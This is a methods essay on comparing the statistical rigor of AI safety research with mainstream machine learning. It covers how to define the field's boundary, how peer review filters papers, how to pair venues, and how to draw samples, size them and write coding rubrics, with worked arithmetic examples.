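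Lists compiled by community members have a different gap. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says it mostly captures work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. Those problems may also be easier to study carefully, so a sample from the list could make the field look more rigorous than it is.

Selecting papers by who wrote them causes more trouble when only one side of a comparison does it. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety research with AI ethics research. They took all their ethics papers from two conferences, but found 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers by searching for work by 35 labs and groups and some individual researchers. This matters less for mapping topics, which was their purpose, but in a comparison of rigor, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the field, the venue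 or the kind of organisation.

#### A classifier that reads abstracts

Software can apply a written definition to far more papers than people can read. ETO developed a classifier using 2,806 titles and abstracts that its staff had labelled as AI safety or not. According to ETO's *Documentation*, other researchers independently labelled 256 of the same papers using the same definition and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

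When ETO tested the classifier against staff labels, 73% of the papers it marked as safety were ones the staff had also marked as safety, and it found 80% of the staff's safety papers. Mistakes like these usually make a real difference between the fields look smaller. Suppose that 60% of safety papers and 40% of machine learning papers follow some good practice. If 27% of the "safety" group is ordinary machine learning, the measured rate for safety is 0.73 × 60 + 0.27 × 40, or about 55%, and a gap of 20 percentage points becomes 15. The effect is smaller if the misclassified papers are borderline cases that resemble safety research.

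### The 2026 conference tracker

The most useful map for this comparison is *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a tracker posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism. It covers every paper that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025, a total of 55,794. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

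- AI safety, meaning work on the most advanced models and on misalignment;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI;
- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Each of these papers also received a score on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety, and one of 17 subdomains:

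| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Multi-agent safety | 45 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Control | 9 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Model organisms | 5 |
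| Monitoring | 53 | Biorisk | 3 |
| | | AI welfare | 2 |

The four largest subdomains contain 73% of the papers. Some well-known lines of safety research have very few. Control, which means limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its users, has nine papers. Model organisms, which are models in which researchers deliberately create a fault to study it, have five.

The tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so its low counts don't mean that few people work on these subjects. The post warns against treating the tracker as a study of the whole field. Giving each paper a single label may also hide some work, since a paper on monitoring an untrustworthy model could count as either monitoring or control. Readers would learn almost nothing about control research from a comparison of rigor that used these conference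 papers.

Another weak point is the line between safety and the neighbouring classes, which the post describes as inherently fuzzy. This matters most for interpretability, the largest subdomain, because it has similar aims to explainable AI, which belongs to a different class. The team revised its instructions to the model until the classification seemed fair by its own criteria, but the post gives no error rate. The post publishes the instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check a sample by hand.

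Defining the field by membership would have made it much smaller, because only about 600 of the 2,328 papers have a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list. ETO's definition would have made it larger, because it includes bias and explainability. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023, while the tracker's figure for 2019 to 2023 is just under 1%. The different definitions may not explain the whole difference, because ETO covers all kinds of English-language research and the tracker covers only three conferences.

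### How the maps differ

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conference venues for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check each match. That left 6,442 papers. They called a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both.

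| Study | Where it looked | Papers counted as safety | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Research worldwide, grouped by citations | 15,197 | Robustness clusters (40%) |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work | 383 | Noise and outliers in data |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conference venues | 2,874, or 3,483 with mixed papers | No breakdown by topic |
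| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences | 2,328 | Interpretability (28%) |

Some of these differences reflect when the studies took place. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The studies' methods also contribute to the differences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research covers many practical problems in current systems, including robustness, but they had searched for words beginning with "robust", which made that finding very likely. Their result is reasonable evidence that such research exists, but only weak evidence that it is central to the field.

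None of these studies was designed to compare rigor. Their lists define AI safety in four different ways, so a researcher who borrowed them would be comparing machine learning with a different set of papers each time.

### How the boundary changes a score

Navaie's ten-paper pilot can show how much this classification matters. It contained four papers on preference training (teaching models from human ratings), three on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and other safety evaluations, two on interpretability and one on robustness. Only the three safety evaluation papers and the robustness paper reported worst-case results, so the overall reporting rate was 40%.

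That figure depends on the mix of topics in the pilot. The tracker has 286 papers on red-teaming, 298 on adversarial robustness, 457 on alignment training and 657 on interpretability. If each topic kept its rate from the pilot, the rate for these 1,698 papers would be

(286 × 100% + 298 × 100% + 457 × 0% + 657 × 0%) / 1,698 = 34%

Suppose one researcher classifies adversarial robustness as ordinary machine learning because people studied it long before the current interest in AI safety. Another researcher counts it as AI safety but leaves out interpretability, as the ICLR subject areas would suggest.

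| Boundary | Papers | Rate of worst-case reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot as Navaie drew it | 10 | 40% |
| Four topics, weighted by the tracker's counts | 1,698 | 34% |
| The same without adversarial robustness | 1,400 | 20% |
| The same without interpretability | 1,041 | 56% |

The rate runs from 20% to 56%, although no paper's score has changed.

Ten papers illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to estimate rates for the field. The robustness rate comes from a single paper, and if that paper had not reported worst cases, the 34% would have been 17%. The categories also don't match exactly, because Navaie grouped safety evaluations with red-teaming, while the tracker counts some of those evaluations separately. The calculation leaves out the 630 safety papers in the other 13 subdomains. Including them could put the rate anywhere from 25% to 52%, depending on how many report worst cases.

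Where the boundary is drawn affects the smaller field's rate far more. In this example, moving the 298 robustness papers out of safety lowers the safety rate by 14 points. Adding them to the 53,466 papers that the tracker did not class as safety could raise the machine learning rate by about half a point at most. So when two studies disagree about how safety compares with machine learning, it makes sense to check first whether they define safety differently.

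### Boundaries that depend on quality

The boundary between two fields is circular if a paper's quality helps determine which field it belongs to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe how communities dispute who is doing "real" safety research. Such disputes are harmless when comparing the fields' topics, but they can predetermine the result when comparing their rigor.

Suppose that 50 of 100 safety papers state the uncertainty of their main result. If a defender of the field excludes 20 of the papers that don't, calling them "not real safety research", the rate rises from 50% to 63% (50 of 80). If a critic instead excludes 20 of the papers that do, arguing that careful technical work is "really just machine learning", the rate falls to 38% (30 of 80). Both may sincerely believe they are only defining the field.

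The LessWrong author who collected papers by citation thinks most of them are not substantive and were written to build academic careers rather than to reduce catastrophic risk. That might justify leaving them off a reading list, but it is a bad reason to exclude them from a comparison, because the field produced them and a reader who picks up a safety paper may well get one of them.

A sensible-looking classification rule can also sort papers by quality. ETO tells its annotators to assume that a paper falls outside AI safety if its argument or subject is unclear. This is a practical way to settle doubtful cases when counting papers, but in a comparison of rigor it would move some badly explained papers out of safety and into machine learning, which would favour safety from the start. ETO also considers papers less likely to be safety research if they rely heavily on benchmark gains to show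 their value. If papers then lost points on the rubric for relying on benchmarks, safety would score better partly by definition.

One way to test a sorting rule is to check whether a person could apply it knowing only a paper's subject, and not its methods or results. "Studies how models deceive their users" passes this test, but "makes a serious contribution to preventing deception" does not. Researchers can still exclude opinion pieces or papers without experiments, as long as they do so in both fields.

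A rule can pass this test even when topic and score are still linked, as with red-teaming and worst-case reporting. The researcher should report such topics separately so readers can see where the difference comes from.

### Papers and people in both fields

Many papers could reasonably count as part of two fields. Adding Roytburg and Miller's 609 mixed papers to their safety group would enlarge it by about a fifth. Their label is crude, because a single ethics keyword makes a safety paper mixed, but the overlap is too large to ignore. A researcher can assign such papers to one field by a fixed rule or report them as a third group. Dropping them is riskier, because it leaves only the papers most typical of each field and may exaggerate the difference between the fields.

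Researchers overlap even more than papers do. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 51% of authors with at least two papers had published on both safety and ethics. The study doesn't measure how many safety researchers also publish ordinary machine learning papers, but it does show that sorting papers into two fields doesn't necessarily sort researchers into two groups. Finding out whether two communities work differently would therefore require classifying authors as well as papers.

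### Choosing the comparison group

The comparison needs to define "mainstream machine learning" as carefully as "AI safety". The broadest comparison group is everything outside the safety class, but this includes work on fairness and explainability, which many people regard as part of safety. Using only the tracker's general capabilities class gives a sharper contrast with research that aims to make systems more capable. A third option is to match papers by type, for instance by comparing safety experiments on language models with other experiments on language models. Matching avoids scoring a proof in learning theory lower because it has no repeated experiments, but the result no longer describes machine learning as a whole.

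The papers being compared should also come from the same years. In the tracker, 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 to 2026, compared with 58% of the rest. If machine learning conferences have tightened their rules over time, a random sample from each group would make safety look more rigorous simply because its papers are newer.

### Fixing the boundary in advance

Researchers should write down the boundary between the two fields before they score any papers, with examples from each side and a rule for doubtful cases. Two people should test the boundary on a small batch of papers from both fields, and the team should settle their disagreements before scoring starts. Someone who won't be scoring the papers can sort them from titles and abstracts alone. If the team has to change the boundary later, it should say so and report the result under both versions.

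The team should also choose two or three other boundaries in advance, which differ on the questions that people dispute, and repeat the comparison under each. One could follow ETO's broad definition, another could move adversarial robustness into machine learning, and a narrow one could keep only the papers that the tracker scored as most central to safety. To score each paper only once, the team can draw one sample that covers all the boundaries and record which of them include each paper. The published list should include those records so that readers who prefer another definition can recalculate the result. If safety looks more rigorous than machine learning under one boundary and less rigorous under another, the team should report both results rather than choose between them.

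## Choosing venues and drawing the sample

After fixing the boundary between the two fields, a team has to decide where to look for papers. This choice can greatly affect the comparison, as it does when people complain that LessWrong posts are worse than reviewed research. Suppose that researchers in two fields each write 100 manuscripts, of which 40 are careful and 60 are careless. Researchers in one field post all 100 on a forum, while those in the other submit theirs to a conference, where reviewers accept 40% of the careful manuscripts and 15% of the careless ones. The conference publishes 16 careful papers and 9 careless ones, so 64% of its papers are careful, compared with 40% of the forum posts. The whole gap of 24 percentage points comes from the reviewers' selection, because researchers in both fields took equal care.

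The effect of peer review depends on how well reviewers can tell careful work from careless work. The best evidence comes from two experiments at NeurIPS that tested the more basic question of whether reviewers agree with one another.

### How well peer review filters

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They randomly chose about 10% of the submissions and had two separate committees review each one. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers (25.9%) that completed the process.

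In the second, larger experiment, in 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*) sent each of 882 papers to two committees without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, and a paper that one committee rejected had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted by the other.

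When the organisers asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the two committees disagreed, 48% of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an individual paper is sound.

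Reviewers also judge much more than rigor. The 2021 review form asked about originality, clarity and significance as well as quality. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. They also found that accepted papers' scores had no significant correlation with how often the papers had been cited seven years later, while among the rejected papers they could trace, those with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, so this is only indirect evidence about care.

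ICLR has never run such an experiment, but it publishes its reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used review scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees and estimated that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The true figure may be somewhat higher. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6%.

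This suggests that reviewers raise the average quality of published papers by less than a one-in-four acceptance rate might imply. But the committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, so a comparison of reviewed papers with unreviewed posts is still biased towards the reviewed papers.

### A filter that varies by topic

Taking both samples from the same conference removes much of this problem, but papers on different topics still go to different reviewers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Among the 146 topics with enough papers, acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing 3D scenes from images.

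Those differences could mean that some topics attract better papers, so the team compared papers with the same average reviewer score. In 2026, among papers that scored close to 5.0 out of 10, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. The gap between topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles of acceptance rate was 15.29 points.

The study also found that, over all six years, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates near a score of 5.0 averaged 52.6%, while the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%, a ratio of eight to one. Xu and colleagues stress that this is the maximum they observed, not a typical difference. Choosing the most extreme topics exaggerates the contrast. Pooling the years may exaggerate it further, because the score a paper needed for acceptance fell between 2024 and 2026, and some topics have more papers from recent years than others.

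Even the median gap includes some chance variation. If two topics each had 100 papers near the same score and a true acceptance rate of 30%, their observed rates would typically differ by about 4.4 points by chance. A joint test of all the topics gives better evidence. In its strictest version, which counts each paper once, a paper's topics help to predict the decision even when its score and year are known (p = 0.028). Topic does seem to matter, but its typical effect may be quite a bit smaller than 6 points.

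This evidence doesn't show whether papers with equal scores differ in quality. Reviewers in one area may be so strict that a 5 from them is equivalent to a 6 elsewhere, and the area chairs who recommend decisions may allow for this. Area chairs may also rely on information in the written reviews that the scores leave out. Xu and colleagues tested simple versions of some explanations. For instance, when they put every area's scores on a common scale, 79% of the spread in acceptance rates between areas remained. More complicated differences in how reviewers use the scale could explain this remaining spread.

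Reviewers in two areas of the same conference may select papers differently, which can distort a comparison of rigor. In the invented example, reviewers accepted 40% of the careful manuscripts and 15% of the careless ones. If reviewers in another area accept 50% and 30%, they will publish 20 careful papers and 18 careless ones, so 53% of their papers will be careful instead of 64%. Anyone who scored the published papers would find a gap of 11 points between two groups of equally careful authors.

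Nobody knows whether AI safety papers face stricter or more lenient selection than other papers, because Xu and colleagues give no figure for AI safety. The closest category they report is ICLR's label for societal and fairness research, one of three areas with unusually low acceptance rates in 2024. They warn that authors may have been unsure what those labels covered, and this label would have missed most safety research anyway.

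#### Sampling submissions instead

A team can avoid the reviewers' filter by sampling from all submitted papers. This is possible with ICLR because it also makes rejected papers public. Huang's data for 2017 to 2025 contain 11,213 accepted papers, 17,426 rejected ones and 7,474 withdrawn ones. The sample should include the withdrawn papers, which made up a quarter of submissions by 2025. Authors often withdraw after bad reviews, so leaving these papers out would bring back part of the filter.

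The same design would fail at NeurIPS, where a rejected paper's reviews become public only if its authors agree. For the 2024 conference, Xu and colleagues found public reviews for about 4,562 accepted papers and only 268 rejected ones, although NeurIPS had rejected roughly four papers for every one it accepted. The few authors who agreed to release the reviews of their rejected papers are unlikely to be typical.

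Accepted papers are the right sample for comparing how reliable each field's published work is. If the aim is to compare how carefully researchers work before reviewers intervene, submissions are better, preferably in the version the reviewers first saw.

### Which venues to pair

Each field publishes in several kinds of venue, and a fair comparison uses the same kind for both. Every such pairing leaves something out.

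| Pairing | What the two samples share | What the pairing leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject areas of one conference | Deadline, length limit and review form | Work that nobody submits to conferences |
| Workshop with workshop | Short papers, often on unfinished work | Most finished work |
| Preprint with preprint | No reviewers' filter | Work that appears only as a post or report |
| Lab blog with lab blog | Company authors and an informal format | Universities and independent researchers |
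| Informal post with informal post | Little or no review before publication | Nearly all of mainstream machine learning |

#### Conferences, workshops and journals

The best-controlled comparison is between two subject areas in the same track of one conference. NeurIPS had three tracks in 2025: the main track, one for datasets and benchmarks, and one for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Each had its own chairs, reviewers and criteria. None was a safety track, so safety papers were spread across all three. A team should compare safety benchmarks with other benchmarks in the same track. If a conference has a separate safety track, differences between its papers and those in the main track may reflect different reviewers and criteria as well as different fields.

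The main weakness of this pairing is its coverage. Some lines of safety research, such as control, hardly appear at conferences, and the safety researchers who do submit there may be those whose habits are most like mainstream researchers'.

Workshop papers cover some of the missing work. The two workshops should be from the same conference and year, and the team should ask the organisers how many reviewers each paper had and what share of submissions they accepted. If one workshop accepted nearly everything and the other accepted a third, comparing them has the same fault as comparing posts with papers, because one sample was screened more strictly than the other.

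Differences in peer review between journals can also distort a comparison. According to *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, the founders of the Alignment Journal plan to pay reviewers and to publish a reviewer's account of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. If payment makes reviewers more thorough, the journal's papers may look better than those from a machine learning journal with unpaid reviewers, even if the researchers worked in the same way.

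#### Preprints

Preprints give the widest coverage of any pairing that works for both fields, since authors can post them without passing peer review. To keep that advantage, the team should include preprints that no conference accepted and score the first version of each preprint, because authors often revise later versions in response to reviewers. The main drawback is that preprints range from rough drafts to the final text of journal articles, and researchers in one field may post drafts earlier than those in the other.

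#### Lab blogs

AI companies tell readers not to treat their research notes as papers. *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog, describes the blog as a "lab notebook" for work that is too preliminary, too narrow or changing too quickly to become a paper. Staff promise to aim for technical soundness but describe no review process. In *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, an OpenAI researcher explains that a lot of the company's safety research had no outlet because it was too short or informal for the main company blog. Anthropic's interpretability team goes further in *Circuits Updates* (2025), asking readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

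Such notes can fairly be compared with notes on mainstream machine learning from the same companies, but not with finished papers. Product announcements are not a good substitute for the mainstream notes, because companies write them for customers. A team may struggle to find enough suitable mainstream notes, since companies have commercial reasons not to share early ideas about making their models more capable.

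A research blog can also include entries that are neither notes nor papers. The list on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* includes advertisements for a fellowship programme, a list of problems that Anthropic's team would like others to study, and a summary of a paper that has its own entry. Someone who sampled the list without sorting it could include advertisements among the entries scored for statistical rigor.

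#### Informal posts

The Alignment Forum also sets a modest standard for posts. According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, people are welcome to post any thought they would mention to a colleague in their lab or to someone at a research workshop.

The AI Alignment Forum shares posts with LessWrong, which affects how to sample from either site. Everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, and Alignment Forum members can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum, according to *welcome and faq*. A non-member's submission appears on LessWrong while it waits for approval on the Alignment Forum, and it stays on LessWrong even if the moderators reject it, according to *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*. A sample of Alignment Forum posts is therefore a selection from LessWrong, made partly by people who had already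 seen the posts, while a sample of LessWrong posts also includes those they passed over and many that aren't research.

Mainstream machine learning has no single counterpart to these forums. Its researchers write informally on personal blogs and social media, and nobody keeps a complete list. A team could compare posts by people who write about both subjects, or collect personal blogs by a fixed rule, but either sample would be a small and unusual part of machine learning. Informal posts are therefore better suited to studying how safety researchers work than to ranking the two fields.

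### Drawing the papers

After choosing the venues, the team needs a sampling frame, the list of papers it will sample from. The frame might be every ICLR submission from 2024 to 2026, sorted into two fields by the boundary rule. Papers missing from the frame cannot be selected, however carefully the team samples.

#### A random draw

Iqbal, Wallach and colleagues (2016) provide a good model in *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature*, which examines how often biomedical researchers share their data and methods. Their sampling frame was PubMed, a huge database of mostly medical research in which each article has a number. They generated 750 random numbers between 10 million and 25 million, then looked up the matching articles in the order the numbers were generated until they had 500 that qualified.

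Articles had to be in English and date from 2000 to 2014. The team checked 742 numbers and reported why 242 failed: 54 had no article, 100 belonged to articles from before 2000, 35 to articles in other languages, and 53 to articles that broke both rules. They compared the publication years of the remaining 500 articles with those of all English articles in the database and found no significant difference. They then dropped 59 articles from fields such as physics and computer science, which left 441.

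Several details are worth copying. The team took the articles in a fixed order, so nobody could skip one that looked dull or hard to score. The inclusion rules depended on language, date and subject, which let team members apply them without judging an article's quality. Because the team counted exclusions by reason, readers can check whether any rule might have distorted the sample.

The team also changed the denominator to suit each question. Of the 441 articles, 304 contained empirical data. For the question about data sharing, the team excluded studies of individual patients, where sharing may not be appropriate. None of the remaining 268 articles gave access to all of its raw data.

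For AI research, the team also needs to keep only one version of each study, because the same work often appears as a blog post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper. Otherwise, work that its authors publicise widely will have several chances of being selected.

#### Why famous papers mislead

Using the best-known papers in each field instead of a random sample can bias the comparison. Papers become famous because their results are striking, useful or controversial, and the relationship between these qualities and rigor can differ between fields. For example, the best-known papers may be the most impressive work in one field and scandals in another.

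In biomedicine, papers in prominent journals were unusually open. Iqbal and colleagues contrast their own, lower result with an earlier study of the 50 most-cited journals, in which 9% of articles made their full data available online. Some of the difference may come from the dates, since the earlier study covered only 2009, but a reader who saw only the prominent journals would still have overestimated how open the literature was as a whole.

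Conference honours are no better as a shortcut. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlight" presentations. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees would have honoured 29 of the duplicated papers and the other set 25, but they agreed on only three. When one set chose a paper for an honour, the other disagreed 88.8% of the time, which Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate is only slightly better than choosing at random.

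If the team is studying the reliability of research that policymakers read, for example, it could give papers with more citations a higher chance of selection. It would have to use the same formula in both fields, and the results would apply only to influential papers.

#### Stratified samples

A simple random sample may contain very few papers of a kind that matters. The conference tracker lists 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 are on interpretability, 286 on red-teaming and nine on control. A random sample of 170 would contain about 48 papers on interpretability, 21 on red-teaming and usually at most one on control.

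In a stratified sample, the team divides the frame into groups, or strata, such as topics or years, and draws a chosen number of papers at random from each. For example, it could draw 50 papers on interpretability and 50 on red-teaming, and include all nine on control if the frame has only nine. This gives small groups enough papers in the sample for separate results, provided that enough exist.

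To describe the field as a whole, the team has to weight the results by the true size of each group. Suppose that 20 of the 50 interpretability papers and 35 of the 50 red-teaming papers follow some good practice. The unweighted rate is 55%. But there are more than twice as many interpretability papers in the frame, so the correct rate for the two topics together is

(657 × 40% + 286 × 70%) / 943 = 49%

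If the team drew the machine learning papers in proportion but forgot to weight the safety papers, it would give safety a false six-point advantage.

#### Matched samples

In a matched sample, the team draws safety papers at random and pairs each with a machine learning paper that shares features such as the conference, track, year and type of study. For example, a safety experiment on language models from ICLR 2025 would be paired with another experiment on language models from ICLR 2025. If several papers fit, the team chooses one at random. Any difference between the two groups then can't come from the features they share.

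Matched machine learning papers represent only the part of their field that most resembles AI safety. Matching also excludes safety papers that have no match, and the team should report how many there were.

Features that depend on a paper's rigor are unsuitable for matching. Review scores are one such feature, since reviewers give lower scores partly because they find mistakes. If safety papers were more careless, a team that matched on scores would tend to pair them with unusually careless machine learning papers, and much of the difference would disappear. A 5 may also not mean the same thing in both fields, a question the study of ICLR scores leaves open.

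### How many papers to draw

The number of papers depends on the size of the difference that the team wants to be able to detect. Suppose that 40% of papers in one field follow a practice and 55% in the other. The team will accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of papers it needs from each field is approximately

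n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With rates of 0.40 and 0.55, this gives 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 papers per field.

Smaller differences need far more papers:

| Rates in the two fields | Papers needed per field |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | About 95 |
| 40% and 55% | About 170 |
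| 40% and 50% | About 385 |
| 40% and 45% | About 1,530 |

With only 50 papers per field, the team would have about a one in three chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 55%. If it found no difference, it could not conclude that the fields were equally careful.

Errors in sorting the papers increase the sample needed. With a classifier as accurate as ETO's, a true difference between 60% and 40% could shrink to one between 55% and 40%, and the team would need about 170 papers per field instead of 95. These counts include only papers to which an item applies. If only half of the papers in each field claim that a method is better than its rivals, the team has to draw about 340 per field to compare how well they support that claim. Papers from one research group also tend to share the group's habits, so 170 papers from a handful of groups provide less information than 170 from many.

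#### When the count is zero

Small samples are especially misleading when a practice never appears. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication. The usual textbook margin of error would be zero, as if ten papers had proved that the practice doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues use a method published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927, which works better for rates close to 0% or 100%. For a count of zero in n papers, Wilson's upper limit with 95% confidence is

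1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For ten papers, this is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%, hence the limit of about 28% for Navaie's pilot. To bring the limit below 5%, a team would have to check at least 73 papers and find no examples.

Iqbal and colleagues chose a sample of 500 articles, expecting about half to contain data. They reasoned that if none of those 250 met a standard, the upper confidence limit on the share meeting it would be no more than 1%. Wilson's method gives about 1.5%, which is still low enough to show that the practice is rare.

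### Papers from different years

Research habits change quickly enough for the mix of years to create a difference between fields. In an automated check of published AI papers, which a later section describes, the average number of mistakes per paper was 3.8 in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Suppose that these averages hold in both fields, so that authors in the same year are equally careful whichever field they belong to. One field has 10% of its papers in 2021 and 90% in 2025, while the other is evenly split:

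0.1 × 3.8 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.69 mistakes per paper

0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × 5.9 = 4.85 mistakes per paper

Papers in the newer field appear to contain 0.84 more mistakes each, or 17% more, entirely because of when they came out. AI safety is the newer field here, since nine in ten of its papers in the conference tracker date from 2024 or later.

On other measures, having newer papers is an advantage. In the PubMed sample, the share of articles with no statement about conflicts of interest fell from 94.4% in 2000 to 34.6% in 2014, so a field with mostly recent papers would look much more open on that item. Because the direction of the bias varies by item, a team can't apply the same correction to all of them.

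The simplest remedy is to draw the same number of papers from each year in both fields. With 85 papers from 2021 and 85 from 2025, both fields in the example would average 4.85 mistakes. If one field has too few early papers, the comparison should start later. It should also separate papers from before and after a change in a venue's rules. In 2021, for example, NeurIPS first asked authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility and other good practices, so its 2020 and 2021 papers were submitted under different requirements.

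## Writing the coding rubric

After drawing the sample, the team needs a rubric for scoring it. The rubric breaks each dimension of rigor into items, each covering one thing a coder can look for in a paper. If the items are clear enough, two coders will give a paper the same score without discussing it.

### A bad item and a good one

Suppose that the team wants to know whether authors allow for chance in their results. A first attempt might read:

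*Is the statistical analysis rigorous? 0 = poor, 1 = adequate, 2 = good.*

If the rubric's wording doesn't specify what to look for, one coder will look for significance tests and another for repeated runs. A third will go by a general impression, which may be influenced by the authors' fame or the coder's opinion of the field.

A usable version takes more space:

| Part of the item | Wording |
|---|---|
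| Question | Do the authors state how much the main result could vary by chance? |
| What to score | The first numerical result in the abstract or, if there is none, in the conclusion |
| Applies to | Results that could change with new data, new raters or a new training run. Otherwise enter "not applicable". |
| Evidence | The paper, its appendices and its official supplements, but not the authors' other papers |
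| Score 0 | No measure of variation for this result |
| Score 1 | A measure of variation, such as an error bar, without both what varied and how many times |
| Score 2 | A measure of variation, what varied, and the number of repeats or cases |
| In doubt | Give the lower score and tick "doubtful". |
| Cannot tell | Enter "unclear" if a file won't open or the text contradicts itself. |
| Record | Copy the sentence that decided the score, with its page number. |

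Under these rules, "84.1% accuracy" scores 0, "84.1 ± 0.3%" scores 1, and "84.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 over five training runs" scores 2.

#### Papers, claims or experiments

The second row sets the unit of coding. A team can score whole papers, single claims or single experiments, and the choice can create a gap between fields. Suppose each experiment in two fields has a 30% chance of having its variation reported, independent of the others, but papers in one field contain two experiments and papers in the other contain six. If an item requires a paper to report variation for at least one experiment, 51% of the two-experiment papers and 88% of the six-experiment papers pass. If it requires variation for every experiment, the figures are 9% and less than 0.1%.

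If coders score one experiment or claim from each paper, the result is 30% in both fields. Coders may disagree about which claim is the main one, so under this item they score the first number in the abstract. That number will sometimes be a minor result, but this will happen in both fields.

#### Score levels

Each level of the rubric should describe something a coder can see. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026), which updates guidelines that journals use to set their rules on openness, is a good model. For computer code, the lowest level requires authors to state whether the code is available and, if so, where. At the next level, they cite code in a trusted repository, and at the highest, an independent party certifies that the deposit and its documentation follow best practice.

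The lowest level requires only a statement of whether the code is available, so authors can meet it by writing "our code is not available." To measure sharing, a coder also has to record what the statement says.

### Which papers an item applies to

An essay with no data can't share its data, so scoring it 0 for data sharing would penalise a field for publishing essays. If coders enter "not applicable" instead, the paper drops out of the denominator for that item. *An empirical assessment of transparency and reproducibility-related research practices* (Hardwicke, Wallach and colleagues, 2020) did this with a random sample of 250 social science articles from 2014 to 2017. Fourteen couldn't be obtained, which left 236 to check for funding statements. Of those, 80 had no empirical data, so 156 remained for the item on raw data. Another five were commentaries or meta-analyses that used existing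 data, which left 151 for the item on research materials, such as questionnaires.

A team with many of the same members then surveyed psychology for the same years, again with 250 random articles and very similar items. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Transparency and Reproducibility-Related Research Practices in Psychology (2014–2017)*, report these results, which appear here beside those for social science:

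| Item | Social science | Psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a funding statement | 74 of 236 (31%) | 142 of 228 (62%) |
| Says materials are available | 16 of 151 (11%) | 26 of 183 (14%) |
| Says raw data are available | 11 of 156 (7%) | 4 of 188 (2%) |
| Raw data that coders could access | 3 of 156 (2%) | 3 of 188 (2%) |

Social scientists reported sharing data more than three times as often as psychologists, but the coders could access data at nearly the same rate in both fields. Most of the social science datasets they could not access had dead links or were available only on request. The sharing rate for the same 156 social science articles therefore depends on the item's wording. It is 2% if the item counts only data the coders could access, 7% if it counts all reported sharing, and 19% if it also counts the 18 articles that named an outside source of data without explaining how to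 get the data used.

In both surveys, the type of study determined which items applied. This is safer than asking coders whether a practice "matters" for a paper, which lets a coder who likes the paper excuse its omissions. Even with matching items, the two surveys aren't a clean comparison of fields, because the social science sample also included papers from psychology journals.

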